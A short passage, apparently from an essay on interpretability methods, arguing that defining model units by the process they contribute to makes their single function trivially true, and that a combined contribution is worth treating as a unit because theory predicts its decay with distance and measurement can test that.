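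Defenders of the reply can say that these cases call for better units, and the factored-process experiment supports them. The heads' combined contribution to one process has a single function, even when the individual heads do not. But this is true by definition, because researchers define the unit by the process it contributes to. "Everything in the model that affects maths" would have one function too, and explain very little. The combined contribution is worth treating as a unit because theory predicts how it should shrink with distance, and measurements can show that prediction to be wrong.
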